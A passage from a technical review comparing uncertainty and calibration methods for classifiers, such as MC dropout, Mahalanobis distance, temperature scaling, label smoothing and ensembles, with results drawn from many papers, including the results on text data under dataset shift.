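where $C$ holds the correlations between units on the training data, $C_S$ is the part of it for the units in $S$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With two units whose correlation is $\rho$, the probability of keeping both is $(1-\rho^2)/(4-\rho^2)$. That is 25% for uncorrelated units but only 6% at a correlation of 0.9, so near-duplicates rarely appear together.

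Vazhentsev and colleagues added a second selection step, in which they generated 100 masks and kept the 50 that differed most from one another. These masks usually leave fewer than half of the units active, which harms calibration, so the researchers also fitted a separate temperature for each mask. The extra computation is less than 0.5% of what full dropout adds.

Using selected masks removed the extra computation of full dropout, but also most of its benefit. The selected masks scored 21.8, 17.6 and 47.9 on MRPC, SST-2 and CoLA, only 2% to 3% below softmax confidence. A different way of combining the passes raised the gain on SST-2 to 10%, which is still small compared with the variation between training runs. Full dropout also outperformed the selected masks on all three tasks with a second encoder, DeBERTa. These results agree with the near-tie that Holm and colleagues found for ordinary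 last-layer dropout.

### Mahalanobis distance

A score based on distance from the training data worked better than the selected masks and needed only one pass. Before using it, the engineer runs the training texts through the fine-tuned network and records the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely representations spread in each direction. The uncertainty of a new text with representation $h$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average:

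$$u(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

Dividing the squared deviation by the variance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training texts vary little. For example, a text two units from the average scores 1 if the variance in that direction is 4, but 16 if it is 0.25.

Mahalanobis distance scored 13.7 on MRPC, 13.1 on SST-2 and 41.7 on CoLA, slightly better than full dropout on each. Vazhentsev and colleagues improved these scores to 13.4, 11.8 and 40.1 by limiting how far a layer in the classifier can stretch the distances between texts. They tuned this version on validation data using the same ranking measure, an advantage softmax confidence lacked. The untuned version also beat softmax confidence, so tuning cannot explain the whole gain.

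Distance from the class averages can reflect ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity, because an ambiguous text can land between the clusters that fine-tuning creates, far from every average. The distance can therefore help find errors even on familiar text. On NER, it did poorly at finding errors in single tokens, with a worse score than softmax confidence (10.3 against 6.1).

### Texts from a class left out of training

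A classifier gets every text from an unknown class wrong, so a good uncertainty score should flag such texts too. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, give the example of an insurer whose system receives a request to insure a hobby drone and replies with a car insurance contract. To simulate an unknown class, they removed one class from the training data and checked whether uncertainty rose on its texts.

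The classifier was a CNN trained without a pretrained encoder, so the results may not carry over to transformers. The missing classes were neutral tweets, film reviews rated 5 out of 10, and Reuters stories about acquisitions. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with whether a text came from a missing class, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation).

| Score | Tweets | Film reviews | Reuters |
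|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, one pass | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the mean, ten passes | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Variance across ten passes | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Variance across passes was nearly useless for finding errors here, even though it should reflect what a model has not learned. Entropy from one pass did at least as well as entropy from ten. The low correlations for film reviews are less surprising, since a review rated 5 can read much like one rated 4 or 6.

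MC dropout also raised the average confidence on ordinary Reuters test stories from 0.90 to 0.94, although averaging normally lowers it. The architecture may be responsible. A CNN of this type keeps only the largest output of each filter, and dropout at a rate of 50% doubles every output it doesn't remove. If dropout comes first, the largest remaining output is often a doubled one, which produces larger logits and higher confidence. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) studied the subject again in a benchmark that covers OOD detection and classification across domains.

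### Accuracy with dropout switched on

Dropout at test time can also make the predictions worse. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 transformers with 4 million to 355 million weights on 800 examples and tested them on 200. In half of the examples, the models had to judge whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was right, and in the other half, whether a sentence was a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They ran 100 passes for each test example.

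Ten of the 19 models were less accurate at a dropout rate of 10% than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa already specialised in answering questions, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. DeBERTa-v3-base fell from 80.0% to 70.0% and ELECTRA from 73.5% to 67.3%. Caiado and Hahsler advise against MC dropout for specialised models.

The average loss across all 19 models was much smaller, at 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The five worst cases more than account for this loss, so the other 14 models must have gained about two points on average. With only 200 test examples, many of the smaller changes in either direction could be chance.

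Caiado and Hahsler also scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, which can understate how well MC dropout predicts. If the correct class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 in three passes, one pass is wrong, but the averaged probability of 0.73 gives the right answer. A news site can avoid any loss of accuracy from dropout by taking the label from an ordinary pass and using the dropout passes only to decide which comments need review. Caiado and Hahsler did not test how well the dropout passes rank errors, so lower accuracy in their results does not rule out a better ranking.

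Caiado and Hahsler also varied where dropout was active. Raising the rate to 60% in the attention layers cut accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 79% to 59%. Raising it instead in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut accuracy to 54%, and raising it in both cut accuracy to 53%. Accuracy on the everyday scenes stayed between 48% and 51% throughout. They conclude that reasoning withstands dropout better than factual recall, but accuracy on these scenes was already near chance with dropout off, so it could hardly fall further.

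### Feeding the uncertainty back into attention

MC dropout normally affects only the final score. Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use it to change how the network reads the text. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score $a_{ij}$, and a softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into weights on the other tokens. UAT-Lite measures how much each token's embedding varies between dropout passes, $U_i$, and shrinks the scores accordingly:

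$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_i}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. In this default version, all the scores for token $i$ shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising a temperature. An unstable token spreads its attention more evenly, but the other tokens do not attend less to it, even though Hossain and colleagues describe the method as giving less weight to unstable tokens.

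$U_i$ also may not measure epistemic uncertainty. When Hossain and colleagues multiplied all the embeddings by a constant, the new ranking of tokens by uncertainty correlated at only 0.10 to 0.23 with the old one. Rescaling every token equally should hardly affect which ones are unfamiliar, so much of the measured uncertainty may be noise from using only ten passes.

They tested the method with BERT on SST-2, SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. The SQuAD 2.0 task is to determine whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and the MNLI task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

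| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Softmax confidence with temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| UAT-Lite, ten passes | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 |

Ordinary MC dropout with ten passes was better calibrated than UAT-Lite on all three tasks, and temperature scaling was far better calibrated than either. Hossain and colleagues report that UAT-Lite reduced ECE by about 20% on average, but the averages they give, 0.107 before and 0.096 after, amount to a 10% reduction. On a GPU, UAT-Lite took 22.7 times as long as a single pass, while temperature scaling added less than a millisecond per batch of 32 texts.

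Neither MC dropout nor UAT-Lite ranked errors clearly better than softmax confidence. On MNLI, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.145 for softmax confidence and 0.148 for both sampling methods. On SQuAD 2.0, MC dropout's area was about 1% lower than softmax confidence's, at 0.315 against 0.319. Hossain and colleagues also tested four datasets from other sources, and MC dropout had a lower area than softmax confidence on only one of them.

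These results are less favourable to full dropout than those of Vazhentsev and colleagues, who used a different encoder, smaller training sets and twice as many passes, any of which could explain the difference. The BERT model got only 72% of the MNLI examples right, well below the roughly 84% BERT usually reaches, so a better-trained model might give different results.

Before temperature scaling, 47% of predictions on SQuAD 2.0 reached a confidence of 0.9, but only 70% of those were right. After scaling, none reached 0.9. Hossain and colleagues treat such losses of coverage as a weakness, but a system that requires 90% confidence should not have accepted those predictions, and an engineer who wants more coverage can lower the threshold.

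### Medical text

A hospital has more reason than most users to run extra passes if the passes catch more mistakes. But the results on medical text are mixed, and most of the gains are small.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well entropy ranks errors, using a measure equivalent to AUROC. They sampled with DropConnect, a relative of MC dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units. They applied it only to the classification layer and averaged three passes. DropConnect improved the ranking on two of six datasets with general encoders, by at most one percentage point, and on four of six with encoders pretrained on biomedical text, by 2.5 to 4.4 points. The choice of encoder made the largest difference. On spoken drug prescriptions, the biomedical encoder raised the AUROC from 65% to 87% without any sampling.

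They did not run this test on MC dropout, but they reported its Brier scores. These were better than the plain classifier's in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

Ambiguous abbreviations make confident mistakes a particular problem in clinical notes. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* gives the example of "ER", which can mean oestrogen receptor, a marker used in breast cancer, or emergency room. In "severe chest pain admitted to ER", the model labelled "ER" as the cancer marker with a probability of 0.999, so no sensible threshold on softmax confidence would have caught the error.

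The same study used several uncertainty scores, each with its best threshold, to filter out false findings in the records of lung and breast cancer patients. MC dropout had a higher F1 than softmax confidence for two of six types of medical information, a lower one for three and the same for one. Its largest gain was 0.013, for drug names. For surgery, both filters lowered F1, from 0.927 without a filter to about 0.90.

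A decision tree that also used the probabilities of neighbouring words had the best F1 for five of the six types. It had an advantage because its training data included examples that experts had marked as true or false findings. Still, it needs only one pass through BERT, and the surrounding words can show whether "ER" means emergency room or oestrogen receptor.

The study then applied the same models, without retraining, to MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. For drug names, MC dropout removed 44% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones, while softmax confidence removed 24% and 2%. The labelled set had about 5,600 true findings and 1,000 false ones, so MC dropout removed roughly 200 more false findings than softmax confidence, but also about 170 more true ones. A stricter softmax threshold might have had a similar effect. For tumours, MC dropout and softmax confidence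 with temperature scaling both removed 77% of the false findings and 1% of the true ones.

The move to MIMIC-III is a dataset shift. Vazhentsev and colleagues found gains with ELECTRA on test data much like the training data, and their measures depend only on how the predictions are ranked by uncertainty. A hospital that automatically accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.9 also needs to know whether those predictions are still correct as often when the records change.

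## The 2019 benchmark of calibration under dataset shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large comparison of how well different methods keep confidence in line with accuracy when the data change. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising records, then tested them on data that differed increasingly from the training data. They trained these networks from scratch, without the pretrained encoders that most text classifiers now use.

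### Methods and data

The benchmark compared softmax confidence with temperature scaling, full dropout, last-layer dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks. It also tested stochastic variational inference (SVI), another approximate Bayesian method, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight and draws new weights for each pass. A last-layer version does this only in the final layer. An automatic search chose each method's settings, such as the learning rate and dropout rate, except on ImageNet.

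The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 10 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. Each classifier was tested on 80 shifted versions of its test set, made by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. This is dataset shift because the distortions change the images but not their correct labels. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. MC dropout used 128 passes per image.

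The advertising data came from a competition run by the company Criteo. They contain 37 million records, each with 13 numbers and 26 categories, and the classifier predicts whether a person clicked on an advert. Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories with random ones at increasing rates to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

### Results on images and advertising data

The table gives the median ECE over the shifted test sets, with the upper quartile in brackets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE at least that high.

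| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Full dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 (0.292) | 0.071 (0.123) | 0.100 (0.136) |

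Softmax confidence was typically off by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two image collections. Temperature scaling, which needs no extra passes, cut the median error by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by about 30% on ImageNet.

Full dropout had a lower median than temperature scaling on both, but it was only slightly better under severe shift on CIFAR-10, where its upper quartile was 0.174 against 0.180 for temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods which account for epistemic uncertainty do much better than temperature scaling as the shift grows. Their CIFAR-10 results support this for deep ensembles but barely for MC dropout.

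Averaging several networks lowers confidence most on inputs where they disagree. Averaging dropout passes does the same, but using one temperature for all inputs cannot. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come merely from having more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, and MC dropout also gained little beyond five passes.

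MC dropout had a worse Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, than softmax confidence on ImageNet. The median scores, not divided by the number of classes, were 0.754 for MC dropout, 0.733 for softmax confidence and 0.667 for ensembles. So MC dropout had better calibrated confidence on ImageNet but worse predicted probabilities overall. The lack of tuning on ImageNet may be part of the reason, since MC dropout had the better Brier score on CIFAR-10, 0.349 against 0.425.

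On Criteo, ensembles had the best median Brier score of all the methods, but their median ECE was no better than that of softmax confidence. MC dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categories.

Results on handwritten digits predicted little about results on the other datasets. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. It did very badly on Criteo, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet and on their text model. Rankings of uncertainty methods based only on digits therefore deserve little weight for other kinds of data.

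### Why a fitted temperature fails under shift

A temperature corrects the relation between logits and accuracy in the validation data, and dataset shift changes that relation. Suppose a two-class moderation model gives every familiar comment a gap of 4 between its logits and is right 90% of the time. Its softmax confidence is 0.98, so the temperature has to bring 0.98 down to 0.90:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}} = 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{4}{\ln 9} \approx 1.82$$

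Then the slang on the site changes. The gap shrinks to 3 and accuracy drops to 65%. The scaled confidence is now

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3/1.82}} \approx 0.84$$

Accuracy has fallen by 25 points and confidence by only 6. The right temperature for the new comments would be about 4.85, but finding it requires labels for some of them. That temperature would also make the model's confidence far too low on familiar comments.

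| Temperature | Confidence on familiar comments (90% right) | Confidence on new comments (65% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 4.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In this example, scaling still reduces the error on the new comments from 30 points to 19, as it did on CIFAR-10. It helps because the model was already overconfident on familiar data. If a model is well calibrated on familiar data, the fitted temperature is close to 1 and scaling changes almost nothing.

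Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that calibration also worsened under shift on satellite and aerial photographs. They trained a simple final layer on top of each of 16 image encoders with fixed weights. Average ECE was below 0.04 on clear images. Under simulated cloud of medium strength, it rose to 0.400 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and it was 0.403 after temperature scaling.

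Temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift if the model is underconfident on familiar data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and sharpens the probabilities. For example, a model with a logit gap of 1.5 has a confidence of 0.82. If its accuracy is 90%, the fitted temperature is 0.68. If shift then reduces the gap to 1.2 and the accuracy to 75%, the unscaled confidence of 0.77 is nearly right, while the scaled confidence of 0.85 is ten points too high.

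This probably happened on Criteo, where temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median negative log-likelihood from 0.79 to 0.83. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a model that always predicted 25% would score a negative log-likelihood of 0.56. A score as high as 0.79 means many confident errors. A temperature above 1 would have made those errors less confident, so the fitted value was most likely below 1.

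Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same pattern in three recent image networks, all underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one network, ConvNeXt, on these photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. It raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.018 at the fourth of five distortion levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

An engineer can also add unfamiliar images to the data used to fit the temperature. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) added photographs of textures to the validation set, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures were unrelated to all eight tasks, which included classifying chest X-rays and tissue slides. Adding them improved calibration under shift for single networks, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on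 unshifted images.

The moderation example has the same trade-off. At a temperature of 3, confidence is 8 points too high on the new comments instead of 19, but 11 points too low on the familiar ones. Whether the higher temperature is worthwhile depends on how often the comments change and how much harm a confident mistake does.

### The text experiment

The text experiment in the 2019 benchmark is much smaller than the image experiments and measures something different. Ovadia and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word, to classify posts from 10 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups. The network had only 32 units and read up to 250 words of each post. It classified 95.5% of the test posts from those subjects correctly. For MC dropout, they used a dropout rate of 10% and five passes.

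The "shifted" texts were posts on the other ten subjects. The paper defines a shifted input as one that still belongs to a known class, but these posts belong to none. They are therefore OOD inputs, like the experiment's completely different texts, which came from a general collection of English sentences.

Every prediction on an unseen subject is necessarily wrong, so accuracy depends heavily on how many of those posts are accepted. Suppose a threshold accepts 800 of 1,000 posts on familiar subjects and 400 of 1,000 on unseen ones, and 780 of the accepted familiar posts are classified correctly. Accuracy among the accepted posts is 780 out of 1,200, or 65%. A method can improve this figure a great deal by rejecting more of the unseen posts, but only slightly by catching errors on familiar ones. The test therefore mostly measures OOD detection. It doesn't measure whether 90% confidence still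 means 90% accuracy after the slang of a news site's readers has changed.

The choice of subjects also made the unseen posts hard to recognise. Ovadia and colleagues trained the classifier on the even-numbered subjects and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. In the usual alphabetical numbering, related subjects are often neighbours, such as baseball and hockey, or PC and Mac hardware, so the classifier learned one sport and was tested on the other.

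Deep ensembles did clearly best and were the only method with consistently higher entropy on the unseen subjects. Full dropout separated familiar posts from the rest more clearly than softmax confidence did, while temperature scaling barely raised the uncertainty on the unseen subjects. Last-layer dropout did worse than softmax confidence and made more high-confidence errors, especially on the general sentences. The paper shows these results only as graphs, so it gives no ECE values for text to compare with those for images.

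*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) later distinguished the two kinds of change for text, using "semantic shift" for new classes and "background shift" for a change of style or source that doesn't affect the label's meaning. The newsgroup test measures performance under semantic shift, and results on one kind of shift may not hold for the other.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) compared detectors on both kinds of shift. For the background shift, it trained models on sentences from film reviews and tested them on Yelp reviews. Some detectors did worse than random guessing at telling the two apart. The suggested reason is that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, so the models were more accurate and more confident on them.

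High confidence on Yelp reviews counts as a failure in a detection test, but it is appropriate for someone who only wants correct labels. When the source of the text changes, a moderator should therefore judge a score by its calibration and by how well it ranks errors, neither of which the newsgroup experiment measured.

### Last-layer dropout under shift

On CIFAR-10, the results for last-layer dropout did not indicate how well full dropout would perform. Last-layer dropout had a median ECE of 0.136, slightly worse than softmax confidence at 0.127, while full dropout reached 0.034. In the newsgroup experiment, the two forms of dropout behaved alike on familiar posts, but last-layer dropout was less uncertain than full dropout on unfamiliar ones.

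This is probably because every pass repeats the mistakes of the earlier layers. Extra passes do not correct those mistakes, and increasing the number of passes had little effect on the Brier score of last-layer dropout on CIFAR-10.

We can therefore infer little about full dropout under shift from studies that test only last-layer dropout. For example, Holm and colleagues found that last-layer dropout and softmax confidence performed about the same on familiar text, but full dropout might still have done better on unfamiliar text. The name "Monte Carlo dropout" often doesn't make clear which version was tested. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, uses it for a single dropout layer before the final layer of an image classifier.

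The evidence against last-layer dropout is also weaker than Ovadia and colleagues suggest when they write that it did worse than softmax confidence on shifted images. In their ImageNet results, last-layer dropout had a lower median ECE than softmax confidence, 0.071 against 0.102, and did about as well as temperature scaling. Its median Brier score was slightly better than softmax confidence's on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, by 0.006 to 0.010.

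They used a dropout rate of only 10% on text, so each pass drops about 3 of the 32 units and the logits vary far less than they would at the 50% rate that Holm and colleagues used. A higher rate might have produced more disagreement between passes on unfamiliar posts, but it would also have added noise on familiar ones.

Some of full dropout's advantage may also come from training with dropout rather than from sampling at test time. On CIFAR-10 and the newsgroups, the softmax networks appear to have trained without dropout, while the MC dropout networks trained with it in several layers. The benchmark doesn't separate the two effects, which would require running the dropout-trained network once with dropout off. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT with dropout anyway, so switching to MC dropout changes only the passes at test time, and the gain could be smaller.

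More dropout does not necessarily help such a model. Hossain and colleagues ran MC dropout on BERT with rates of 20% in the attention layers and 30% in the feed-forward layers, and calibration was no better than with 10% everywhere.

Ensembles that vary only the last layer have a similar limitation. Lehmann and colleagues trained five final layers on top of each fixed encoder and averaged their probabilities. This lowered ECE somewhat under medium cloud, but most of the calibration error remained. For one of the encoders, it raised ECE by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

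### Ensembles and Bayesian networks in later benchmarks

Later image benchmarks mostly confirm the advantage of full ensembles. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) replaced the artificial distortions with real changes, such as wildlife cameras in new places and satellite photographs from different years. Ensembles of convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than single models.

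They also found that ensembles tend to become underconfident when the single models are already well calibrated. The 2019 figures provide weak evidence of this. At the lower quartile of the CIFAR-10 distortions, where calibration was still good, ensembles had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of only three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Under shift, fitting a temperature for each network before averaging worked better than fitting one afterwards. A likely reason is that the average is often underconfident on familiar data, so a temperature fitted afterwards sharpens it and removes some of the underconfidence that helps under shift. The texture photographs that had helped single networks often made ensembles worse.

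Experiments suggest that approximating Bayesian inference more closely can make networks less robust to dataset shift, so ensembles and MC dropout may help for some other reason. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes a great deal of computation, to get close to the exact posterior. The resulting networks outperformed large deep ensembles in a range of tests but were less robust to shift than conventionally trained networks. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) also found Bayesian networks fragile when the test images were corrupted or came from another source.

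In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did much worse than ordinary ensembles on the distorted CIFAR-10 images, with an average accuracy of 71.1% against 78.5% and an ECE of 0.079 against 0.042. Seligmann and colleagues found that MC dropout's predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than a deep ensemble's were, although ensembles had coped better than MC dropout with strong shift in the 2019 benchmark. The dispute over whether MC dropout is truly Bayesian therefore has little bearing on how well it copes with shift.

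### Calibration on familiar data as a guide

Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods on the same architecture, concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) revised this conclusion in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after comparing architectures across 180 image models. The architectures best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs also tended to be the best calibrated on shifted ones.

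Calibration also worsened more slowly under shift in the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, two newer designs without convolutions, than in other models. Within most families, larger models stayed better calibrated under shift. Minderer and colleagues suggest that, for the two newer designs, losing accuracy matters more in practice than losing calibration.

Lehmann and colleagues found almost no such carry-over in 2026. They ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clear images and again under medium cloud, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the encoders had very similar ECEs on clear images, so chance may have determined much of the first ranking. The cloud was also severe, cutting average accuracy from 84% to 34%.

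Such a severe shift also makes confidence less useful for ranking errors. When Lehmann and colleagues let the models abstain on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence, the gain in accuracy on the rest shrank to almost zero as the cloud thickened. For a moderator with a review queue, this is worse than miscalibration, because temperature scaling cannot reorder the queue when there are only two classes.

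### From images to text

The argument about temperature scaling applies to text as much as to images, because it concerns only logits and accuracy. Last-layer dropout has the same limitation in both. The ranking of the methods is harder to transfer to text, because image distortions grow in small steps and nearly always make the task harder, while a change of text source brings new words and topics and can make the task easier, as it did with the Yelp reviews.

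Even among images, the findings depend on how the network was trained. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned recent networks on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with the error rate as the distortions got stronger. They attributed the same networks' robustness on ImageNet to training, especially pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. A classifier fine-tuned on a few thousand comments is probably closer to the skin-lesion case.

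Real shifts can also be milder than the strongest distortions. *Laplace Redux* (2021) tested five datasets with real shifts, including toxic comments that mention different groups of people. Its method, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, was much better calibrated than a single plain network, but only about as well calibrated as temperature scaling or an ensemble. A temperature fitted on familiar data can therefore still help when the shift is moderate.

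Seligmann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against assuming that the image ranking holds for text. In their experiments, ensembles of a fine-tuned encoder gave no benefit on two text tasks. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That cannot be the whole explanation, since their convolutional networks also started from shared pretrained weights and still gained from ensembling.

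## Pretrained language models under a change of domain

Pretraining exposes an encoder to a large and varied body of text before fine-tuning. Tweets or restaurant reviews may therefore be more familiar to BERT than unseen newsgroups were to the small LSTM in the 2019 benchmark. Most of the tests below involve a change of domain, which is dataset shift caused by a new source of texts.

### BERT and RoBERTa on new sources

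Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested them on familiar data and on a harder source:

- Natural language inference, from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, to MNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing.
- Paraphrase detection, from pairs of Quora questions (QQP) to pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
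- Commonsense reasoning, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, from SWAG to its adversarial variant HellaSWAG.

The table gives BERT's results, averaged over five training runs. The accuracy is that of the ordinary model.

| Test data | Accuracy (%) | ECE, softmax confidence | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 90.0 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
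| MNLI (shifted) | 73.5 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| QQP (familiar) | 90.3 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 87.6 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 79.4 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 34.5 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.057 |

BERT needed almost no correction on data similar to its training data, but its ECE was roughly three to five times as high on the new sources. RoBERTa's ECE was lower than BERT's on MNLI (0.036), but it was also high on tweets (0.096) and HellaSWAG (0.119).

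ESIM, an older network without pretraining, had an ECE of 0.128 on MNLI and 0.196 on HellaSWAG, clearly worse than the pretrained encoders. On tweets its ECE was 0.084, about the same as BERT's and slightly better than RoBERTa's, so pretraining evidently does not improve calibration under every shift.

BERT was much less confident on HellaSWAG than on SWAG. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so BERT's average confidence was at least 77% on SWAG and at most 47% on HellaSWAG. Its confidence therefore fell by about 30 points or more, but its accuracy fell by 45 points.

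The failure on tweets was different, because accuracy fell only slightly. If BERT was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% on tweets and at most 93% on Quora questions, so its confidence rose while its accuracy fell.

The fitted temperatures show why scaling helped in one case and not in the others. On familiar data, the best temperature for BERT was 1.20 on SNLI, 1.34 on QQP and 0.99 on SWAG. On the corresponding shifted data, it was 1.41, 2.91 and 3.61, but finding those values requires labels from the new source. For the move from SNLI to MNLI, the two temperatures are close, and scaling halved the ECE. For HellaSWAG, the temperature fitted on SWAG left the probabilities almost unchanged, although they needed to be much softer.

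### Label smoothing

Label smoothing reduces overconfidence during training and still needs only one pass per text. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class $y$. Label smoothing lowers this target and shares the rest among the other classes:

$$t_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } k = y \\ \alpha/(K-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Desai and Durrett set $\alpha = 0.1$, so with three classes the targets are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A network that learned these targets exactly would never be more than 90% confident.

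Label smoothing made BERT's calibration worse on all three familiar datasets and better on all three shifted ones. RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG fell from 0.119 to 0.021, but on MNLI it rose from 0.036 to 0.045. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports the same pattern, including the exception for RoBERTa on MNLI. Label smoothing thus resembles the deliberately high temperature in the earlier moderation example. It gives up some calibration on familiar comments to protect calibration on new ones, so it is a poor choice for a site whose comments rarely change.

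### Model size and the amount of pretraining

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, repeated two of these shifts with smaller versions of BERT. On in-domain SNLI data, the smallest model, with 4 million weights, was as well calibrated as BERT-base, with 110 million (ECE of 0.026 and 0.027). The table shows the results of testing the SNLI models on MNLI.

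| Model | Layers | Accuracy (%) | ECE, softmax confidence | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 47.7 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 63.1 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| ALBERT | 12 | 67.1 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 69.9 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.050 |

The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they stayed more accurate. If each model was overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 67% for BERT-tiny and 77% for BERT-base, but BERT-tiny's accuracy had fallen much further. ALBERT has only 12 million weights because its layers share them, yet it came close to BERT-base, so the number of weights cannot be the most important factor.

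Model size made little difference to calibration when the domain changed from Quora questions to tweets, where all the models kept their accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 for BERT-tiny and 0.076 for BERT-base.

Small models can be poorly calibrated even on familiar data. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03 when detecting errors in radiology reports, but a four-layer model had an ECE of 0.165.

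None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining, since the models also differ in size or design. Roschewitz and colleagues came closer to isolating it, using image models. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration under shift tended to get worse with size, while a pretrained network was better calibrated than one of the same architecture trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that both a larger pretrained model and more pretraining data helped. The two results are compatible if extra size helps mainly when there is enough pretraining data.

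### A comparison of 120 pipelines

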